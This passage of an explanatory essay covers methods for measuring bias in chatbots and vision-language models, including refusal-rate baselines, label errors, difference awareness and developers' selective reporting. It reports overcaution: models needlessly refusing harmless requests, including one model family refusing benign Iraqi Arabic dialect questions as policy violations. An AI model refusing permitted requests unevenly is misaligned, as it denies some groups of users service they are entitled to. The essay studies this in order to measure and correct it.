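| White men | 70% | 0.11 |
| Black women | 60% | 0.28 |
| Black men | 75% | 0.09 |

If each group contributed the same number of questions, an evaluator who compared only the two races would find 70% and 67.5% and miss most of the problem.

Zhong and colleagues also tried two remedies: taking the majority answer to several versions of a question, and removing signs of the user's group from the prompt. They measured the divergence between groups' answers, where zero means that two groups get the same mix of answers. The remedies reduced the largest divergence only from 0.28 to 0.22.

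These results show that phrasing can change the quality of an answer, but not that Black women get worse answers, because no Black women wrote the questions. LLaMA may have produced a caricature of how they write. It may also have dropped or blurred a fact while rewriting, which would have changed the task. Using real users' messages would avoid the caricature, but someone would have to decide which messages ask for the same thing. Even then, if one group's messages were less clear, a gap in answer quality might reflect missing information that no model could supply.

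### Comparing overall rates

Groups may also differ in what they ask about or, when a model assesses people, in what the model sees. A comparison of overall rates does not adjust for any of these differences. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (*FairLens*, 2026) made such a comparison for eight vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They asked the same 69 questions on hiring, law and healthcare about each of 1,505 photographs of faces, but did not match the people in different groups by expression, clothing or anything else.

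Overall rates are easier to interpret here than in lending, because the right answer to each question is the same for every group. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a security threat or a good candidate for promotion, so the right answer to many of the questions is "Cannot tell". Other questions state the relevant fact, for example that a candidate is qualified. A perfect model would therefore show no gap between groups, and differences in base rates cannot explain a gap.

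The researchers compared how often each group got an adverse answer, such as "Suspect" or a refusal to offer an interview. Averaged across models, the gaps were between 1.2 and 3.4 percentage points, depending on the field and on whether they compared genders, races or age groups. But a small gap can be a large ratio when adverse answers are rare:

| Model and field | Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap (points) | Ratio |
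|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare | Asian people: 0.1% | Black people: 0.9% | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | Women: 0.3% | Men: 1.4% | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | Women: 0.8% | Men: 3.5% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, healthcare | Women: 46.2% | Men: 58.0% | 11.8 | 1.3 |

Khazaie and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, but a ratio can depend on very few answers, as the ratio of nine does. Six healthcare questions about 171 Asian faces produce 1,026 answers, so 0.1% is a single answer. One more adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

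The ratio also depends on which answers we count. The four-fifths rule in employment law compares groups' rates of favourable decisions. On that basis, InternVL3's ratio is 99% and Llama-3.2-Vision's is 78%, so only Llama-3.2-Vision falls below the rule's 80% threshold.

Equal rates can also conceal a model that treats everyone badly. On some questions about a person's role or condition, the researchers counted how often each model gave an answer when it should have said "Cannot tell":

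| Model | Unsupported answers | Largest gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 99.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.9% | 4.4 |
| Ovis2.5 | 5.4% | 7.1 |

Llama-3.2-Vision has the smallest gap of the eight models because it guesses about nearly everyone, which leaves little room for a difference. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would prefer it to Ovis2.5, even though patients and suspects of any race would be much safer with Ovis2.5. Similarly, a worthless hiring tool can pass a bias audit.

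A model that does well on multiple-choice questions can still show bias in free text. InternVL3 answered 88% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but another language model, used as a judge, found bias based on appearance in 10% of InternVL3's written replies. GPT-5.2 answered 77% correctly, and the judge found bias in only 1.8% of its replies.

When the right answer is the same for everyone, a gap between groups too large to be chance shows that a model makes more mistakes about one group's photographs. It does not show that the model reacted to race or gender, because the photographs may also differ in lighting, expression or dress. An evaluator could generate images that differ only in apparent race, but Khazaie and colleagues avoided artificial faces because the software that makes them can introduce its own biases.

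### When the answer should depend on the group

Sometimes the correct answer differs between groups, so a difference in a model's answers isn't always a sign of a fault. For example, the United States can draft men into the military but not women, and a chatbot that says the rules are the same for both is wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 earlier tests of bias in language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group.

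One evaluation of language models has eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half the questions in each set should be answered by distinguishing between two groups, and half by treating them the same. Four sets are about facts, such as American law. For example, an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The other four are about values, such as which of two stereotyped remarks is more harmful.

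Let A be the number of the 1,000 "different" questions on which the model picks the right group, and let W be the number of the 1,000 "same" questions on which it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

A model that always answered "no difference" would score zero on difference awareness. A model that always picked a group, and chose the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing would score a third on both.

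Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored best on two popular bias tests, BBQ and a test of decisions such as loans and hiring, with at least 0.95 out of 1. They rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased nearly always made its difference awareness worse, even on questions of fact. For example, its answer might change from the correct one, that women were overrepresented in an occupation, to the claim that neither sex was.

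A low score on the factual questions means the model got facts wrong, but on the other sets it may only mean that the model's answers reflect different values from the researchers'. Those sets include questions about whether a white American should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party and whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Reasonable people disagree about these, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

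Researchers also disagree about why models do badly. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four sets about values. They had each model first say whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, then answer in light of that label. Compared with four single-step methods, this gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set.

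They also identified the units in seven of the models whose activity changed most when they gave the model one label or the other. In six of the seven, the units linked to equal treatment were more active in over 70% of scenarios when the model answered normally. Switching off the units linked to either principle made the model worse at applying that principle.

This is fairly good evidence that the models have a default that a different prompt can change, but weaker evidence that they can identify when to depart from it. Half of the questions in each set call for different treatment, but Llama-3-8B labelled at least 98.9% of the questions in every set "different". For that model, the first step was little more than an instruction to distinguish between groups, and Wang and colleagues had already found that such instructions raise difference awareness and lower contextual awareness. GPT-5.6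 Luna chose "different" for 11% of the questions in one set and 97% in another.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' labels with the correct ones. The answers improved on two sets but changed little on the other two, where deliberately wrong labels sometimes led to equally good answers. A model can therefore give the benchmark's preferred answer without correctly judging whether the groups should be treated differently.

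Wang and colleagues include no questions about medicine, where ignoring a patient's group can directly harm the patient. For example, a diabetes test can be worthwhile for an Asian patient but not for a white patient of the same age and size. If a chatbot correctly gave the two patients different advice, an identity swap would record the difference as a gap. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT's help did not create or worsen racial or gender bias in clinicians' decisions, and a 2024 study in which GPT-4 relied on stereotypes when it made up descriptions of patients. Neither result shows whether a chatbot changes its advice when a patient's sex or age calls for it.

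Age can matter outside medicine too. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than before. If an evaluator sent the same request, one covered by those limits, as a 15-year-old and as a 40-year-old, identical replies would mean that the model had either failed to apply the limits to the 15-year-old or wrongly applied them to the 40-year-old.

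## Choosing the baseline for a comparison across user groups

If a chatbot refuses one group's requests twice as often as another's, it may be applying a stricter standard to that group, or the group may be sending more requests that any careful chatbot would refuse. Published evaluations of language models differ in what they hold equal when comparing groups, and an invented example shows how much that choice can matter.

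### Two groups with different requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests from group X and 10,000 from group Y. Reviewers label each request by how much harm an answer could do to other people. The chatbot refuses the same share of each type, whoever sent it:

| Type of request | Share refused | X: sent | X: refused | Y: sent | Y: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 8,000 | 80 |
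| Borderline | 20% | 800 | 160 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Harmful | 95% | 200 | 190 | 500 | 475 |
| All | | 10,000 | 440 (4.4%) | 10,000 | 855 (8.55%) |

The overall refusal rate is almost twice as high for group Y, but a comparison at equal risk shows no gap.

Suppose the developer tries to close the overall gap by relaxing the rule for group Y, so that the chatbot refuses 1% of the group's benign requests, 5% of its borderline ones and 57% of its harmful ones. The chatbot then refuses 80 + 75 + 285 = 440 of group Y's requests, or 4.4%, the same rate as for group X. But it now applies a different standard to each group, and it answers 215 of group Y's harmful requests instead of 25.

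Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, use a formula that separates the two situations. They measure how often a model refuses each type of prompt from a group, then average these rates using the mix of types in the whole dataset:

adjusted rate = Σ Pr(refusal | group, type) × Pr(type).

Across our two groups combined, 85% of requests are benign, 11.5% borderline and 3.5% harmful. Under the single standard, the adjusted rate is 6.5% for each group, so the gap before adjustment came from the groups' different mixes of requests. Under the two standards, the adjusted rate is 6.5% for group X and 3.4% for group Y, a gap that the different mixes had hidden.

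Al Hasan and Biswas applied the formula to open-weight models, grouping prompts by the people they mention rather than by who sent them. The adjustment changed some groups' refusal rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares unadjusted rates across targeted groups, which is valid only if the prompts about each group are equally harmful.

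Comparing the groups at equal outcome gives yet another result. Suppose that all of the benign requests, half of the borderline ones and none of the harmful ones come from people who mean no harm. Under the single standard, the chatbot refuses 1.8% of group X's well-meant requests (170 of 9,400) and 2.6% of group Y's (230 of 8,750). This gap is again due to infra-marginality, because a larger share of group Y's well-meant requests are borderline.

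### When the labels are wrong

The comparison at equal risk has given the right answer so far, but it relies on the reviewers' labels. Suppose that group Y really sends the same mix of requests as group X. The reviewers do not know group Y's dialect well, and they misread 1,000 of its benign requests. The chatbot learned from similar labels and makes the same mistakes. This is what happens to group Y's benign requests:

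| Reviewers' label | Benign requests | Share refused | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Borderline | 700 | 20% | 140 |
| Harmful | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| All | 9,000 | 5.6% | 505 |

The labels now give the same counts as in the first table, so the comparison at equal risk still shows no gap. But the chatbot refuses 5.6% of group Y's benign requests and 1% of group X's. The overall gap was misleading when the labels were right, but it is now a better guide than the comparison at equal risk.

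Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) describe a similar case with real models in *Qistas*. Their earlier test of Iraqi Arabic was meant to measure competence, but they found by accident that one family of models refused harmless questions about dialect, treating them as policy violations.

The error does not have to be large. If the mislabelled requests always split between borderline and harmful in the same proportion, these are the results:

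| Benign requests mislabelled | Share of group Y's requests | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 2% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.6% |

Mislabelling 2% of group Y's requests is enough to nearly double the chatbot's refusal rate on the group's benign requests. Error rates this high are realistic. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) cites an analysis that found mistakes in up to 37% of the annotations in a well-known image dataset.

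A table like this is a simple sensitivity check. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed a formal version for risk scores that rely on arrest records and found that even small biases in the records can put a conclusion about fairness in doubt. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) covers several kinds of measurement bias and reports that realistic errors can make the range of possible results too wide to be useful. A sensitivity check may therefore leave open whether there is a gap.

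Evaluators of a chatbot can often narrow the range by rereading the requests. Suppose people who know the dialect judge 100 of group Y's refused requests, chosen at random, without seeing the original labels. These judges should find about 9 benign requests if the labels were right, and about 59 if the original reviewers had mislabelled 1,000 requests. This check is an inference from the example, and it would not work if the new judges made the same mistakes as the original reviewers.

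### Fairness criteria as evidence

The overall gap was misleading in one version of the example and informative in another. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that the same is true of all statistical fairness criteria. Fleisher holds that satisfying any one of them is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be fair, and concludes that they are evidence about fairness rather than conditions for it.

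Fleisher proposes that we use a fairness criterion by first working out what results a fair system would produce, given the moral reasons that matter in the case and what we know about its social and causal background. If the actual results differ, either the system is unfair or we have misunderstood the background.

New information can defeat such evidence in two ways. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. For example, the overall refusal gap suggests that the chatbot is stricter with group Y, but learning that group Y sends more harmful requests undercuts this. Learning that the reviewers misread the dialect then undercuts the explanation that harmful requests caused the gap. A rebutting defeater leaves the link intact but gives a stronger reason to reject the conclusion. For example, Lisa's coat on the rack suggests that she is in the office,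 but a trustworthy colleague's word that she is out outweighs it.

Fleisher also warns against "news management", changing a system so that it passes a test without removing what made it unfair. Suppose the labels are wrong and the developer equalizes the overall rates by relaxing the rule for group Y, as before. Wrongful refusals fall from 5.6% to 3.2% of group Y's benign requests, which is still three times group X's rate, but the chatbot now answers 86 of group Y's 200 truly harmful requests instead of 10. Correcting the labels would reduce wrongful refusals to 1% without causing the chatbot to answer more harmful requests.

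Fleisher's treatment of COMPAS is less convincing. Fleisher suggests that the unequal false positive rates outweigh the evidence from calibration because unnecessary detention is so serious. But the seriousness of detention does not affect how strongly the gap indicates a double standard, and a single threshold applied to everyone could have produced the gap. Fleisher's better argument is that the difference in rearrest rates itself results from injustice. If so, the gap is evidence about American society and its courts as a whole. Fleisher objects to separating a system's own bias from the injustice around it, but an auditor has good reason to do so because the two require different remedies.

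### An order of questions

Fleisher's procedure doesn't specify which facts to establish first. The examples suggest the order below, which is itself an inference and not a published protocol:

| Question | Answer | Comparison it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system give or withhold? | Something everyone can have cheaply | Each group's level of service | Inference from a case of Fleisher's |
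| What should the decision depend on? | Risk to others | Decisions at equal risk | Inference from the case for one threshold |
| | The user's need | Decisions among people with the same need | Loi and colleagues |
| | Nothing, because everyone should get good service | Quality on the same task | Inference |
| Can anyone measure this without relying on the model? | No | Matched pairs, with overall rates as a warning | Alseelawi and Aljumaily for pairs; inference for overall rates |
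| Should group membership change the right answer? | Yes | Accuracy, judged by each group's own right answer | Inference from tests of difference awareness |
| Is a gap in risk itself at issue? | Yes | Overall rates, as well as decisions at equal risk | Inference from Fleisher on COMPAS |

Fleisher imagines a city where Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint in their homes. Removing the paint is cheap and leaving it could poison children, so the city's AI system gives every house the maximum score. The scores are not calibrated within groups, but nobody has a complaint, because everyone gets what they need. Many chatbot replies are like this, since a good answer for one user takes little from anyone else. In these cases, it matters more whether each group gets good answers than whether the groups' results match exactly.

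Unequal treatment of equally harmless people is harder to justify when it imposes a burden than when it gives a benefit. Fleisher cites a case by Clinton Castro in which a court gives free anger-management vouchers to defendants with high risk scores. Harmless men receive them more often than harmless women, which seems fair. If the court used the same scores to jail people, harmless men would have a much stronger complaint.

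When an answer could hurt someone else, as in the refusal example, the risk of answering is what matters. Need matters more when a school gives cash to students who would otherwise drop out. Loi and colleagues argue that students who need the money should be equally likely to get it, whatever their race. The corresponding test for a chatbot might look only at users in crisis and compare how often it refers those in each group to a helpline.

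For ordinary requests, everyone should get a good answer, so the evaluator can compare how often each group gets one when its members ask for the same thing in their own words. If the service is a score, calibration may be the better test. Fleisher gives the example of a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they can repay a loan. A given score should mean the same thing for Black and white users. If base rates differ, we should expect a calibrated score to have unequal false positive rates, so that inequality would not be evidence of unfairness.

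An evaluator cannot use a model's own judgment of risk to check that model. Using other models as judges helps only partly. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, whose judgments largely matched on needless refusals but often differed on whether a model had complied with a harmful request. Alseelawi and Aljumaily write pairs of requests that differ only in the group they name or in whether they use standard or Iraqi Arabic, so they don't need to estimate risk. A reviewer must be certain that a well-behaved model would answer the request when the group is left out. The paired requests have equal risk by design, but they cover only what someone thought to write.

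Even then, people may disagree about what to hold equal. One of the two reviewers thought that naming a religious sect could change whether a request was legitimate. In other cases, group membership clearly matters. If a man and a woman, both 50, ask which cancer screenings they are due for, the correct lists differ, so the evaluator should check each reply against the correct list for that person.

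Sometimes the right answer depends on values. Zhang and colleagues contrast two benchmark questions about whether to recruit more people of a particular race, one for sewing machine operators and one for college teachers. The benchmark's answers are "neither" for sewing machine operators and "Black Americans" for teachers, because Black Americans are underrepresented among teachers. A model's different answer may only reflect a different view of affirmative action. For questions of value, Alseelawi and Aljumaily measure only whether a model treats the two versions alike.

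Suppose group Y sends more borderline questions about drug doses because its members have less access to doctors. A comparison at equal risk shows that the chatbot applies one standard to both groups. But the overall rates show that group Y goes without an answer more often, which might lead the developer to find a safe way to answer such questions for everyone.

These answers indicate where to look first and are not requirements for a fair system. Some philosophers treat each criterion as a requirement in the right context, a view that Fleisher calls contextualism. Fleisher objects that even in that context, a small change to the case can lead a fair system to violate the criterion. For instance, the school might give more help to Black students to redress past wrongs. More Black students would then receive money and still drop out. Fleisher considers this fair, although many people would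 disagree.

### Reporting several comparisons

No single comparison is enough to tell the three versions of the refusal example apart:

| Refusal rates, X and Y | One standard, correct labels | Two standards, correct labels | One standard, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 4.4%, 8.55% | 4.4%, 4.4% | 4.4%, 8.55% |
| Requests labelled borderline | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% | 20%, 20% |
| Truly benign requests | 1%, 1% | 1%, 1% | 1%, 5.6% |

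Only the middle case has a gap in the second row, and only the last case has one in the third row, so an evaluator needs both rows.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar approach for predictive models. They advise evaluators to publish ordinary results for each group alongside results that control for differences between the groups. Evaluators should use domain knowledge to choose the controls, because the right ones depend on how the groups differ.

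Suppose a model that ignores group performs worse for one group of patients than another. If patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the disease whatever their group, but some symptoms are more common in one group, controlling for symptoms will explain the gap. If the disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both, controlling for who has the disease will explain the gap. In most other cases neither control is enough, and evaluators need the best possible estimate of each patient's risk.

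Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poor model can pass a controlled comparison. Alseelawi and Aljumaily therefore publish response rates next to every measure of equal treatment, so that a model can't look fair by refusing everyone.

They also refuse to combine their results into one score. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, combine eight fairness measures, expressed as ratios, and let the people affected negotiate the weight of each, partly to counteract the developers' own bias. Negotiation may help people choose between models, but a combined score can hide a large gap in one measure. A reasonable compromise, though this is an inference, is to agree on the weights before seeing the results and to publish the result for each measure.

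### Differences and ratios

A small difference between two low rates can correspond to a large ratio, as in the tests of vision-language models. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They asked the researchers who wrote five papers why they had used differences, and all replied that earlier work had done so.

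Yeh and colleagues define the relative gap as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. This is the same as

relative gap = difference / larger rate.

No rate exceeds 1, so the relative gap is never smaller than the difference. Limiting the relative gap to 0.05 therefore also limits the difference to 5 percentage points. But a difference of 5 points can correspond to any relative gap from 0.05 to 1.

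This argument favours ratios, but a ratio still depends on which answers we count. These are the figures for the refusal example under one standard:

| | Group X | Group Y | Difference | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 4.4% | 8.55% | 4.15 points | 0.49 |
| Answered | 95.6% | 91.45% | 4.15 points | 0.04 |

A developer who reports only the ratio of two groups' answer rates can make the gap between them look trivial. A chatbot could answer every request from one group, refuse a fifth of the other's, and still pass the four-fifths rule.

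The difference shows how many more people are affected, here 415 per 10,000 requests. The ratio of refusals shows how unevenly the burden falls, but it is unstable when refusals are very rare. Yeh and colleagues say it is best to show how the two measures relate for the model in question. Judging from these examples, publishing the underlying counts would also help, because readers could then calculate either measure.

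### Choosing the flattering baseline

If the right comparison depends on context, a developer can look at the results first and then choose a context that suits the developer. In the refusal example, a developer who applies two standards could report that overall refusal rates are equal, and a developer whose labels are biased could report that refusal rates are equal within each label.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, show with real data that the choice of fairness measure can change which group a model appears to be biased against. They trained a model to predict how much medical care people would use, then calculated 12 fairness measures for it. Four indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people.

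A developer can also hide a gap by making the test less sensitive. In the same data, the racial gap in equal opportunity was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. When Meding and Hagendorff corrected for 134 tests, one for each yes-or-no attribute they could test for bias, the interval widened to include zero. The correction protects against false alarms, but a developer who wants to find no bias could exploit it by testing many irrelevant attributes.

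A model's fairness score can change even when the measure stays the same. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) evaluated models that predict who has public health insurance. They combined two ways of grouping races, two ways of treating small groups and seven test populations, such as only people in Los Angeles or everyone except non-citizens. This gave 28 ways to evaluate the same model, and the choice greatly affected its fairness score. They propose running every plausible evaluation and publishing the whole range. That makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result, though somebody still has to decide which evaluations are plausible.

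The main reply to the objection is to choose the baseline in advance. Meding and Hagendorff recommend that evaluators justify their measure and register their plan publicly before they collect data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, includes a check on whether an evaluation's developers did this before building it.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their hypotheses, measures and rules for excluding data before testing any model. They also calculated the smallest effects their tests could detect. Their refusal test will have 50 pairs of requests. If a model refuses only one of the two requests in 15 of those pairs, the test can reliably detect a bias only if about 84% of those refusals affect the same group. To detect a three-to-one imbalance, they would need about 30 pairs with a single refusal. Without this calculation, a developer could run a small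 test, find no bias and present the result as evidence of equal treatment.

A plan is useful only if the test it describes is sound. When Alseelawi and Aljumaily reviewed a first draft of their questions, 24 of the 25 sets failed at least one check. Three prompts included instructions to show the balance that the prompts were supposed to measure.

Registration also does not stop developers from choosing a baseline they already expect to make their model look good. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour is fairly stable within a family of models, so results for an old model may be a good guide to the next one. Outside evaluators can avoid tuning a test to a particular model by committing to the test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who registered their analysis on March 25, 2026, and then ran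 it on six models released later. Committing early does not ensure that the baseline is a good one, though. It seems sensible for someone other than the developer to choose it, with advice from the groups concerned, and to publish the answers to the questions above as the justification.

Evaluators will sometimes find that the baseline they registered was wrong, for instance because the labels misjudge one group's dialect. Alseelawi and Aljumaily allow changes but promise to record each one publicly, with its date, reason and effect. An evaluator of the invented chatbot could switch to corrected labels, record the change in the same way and publish the results under both sets of labels.
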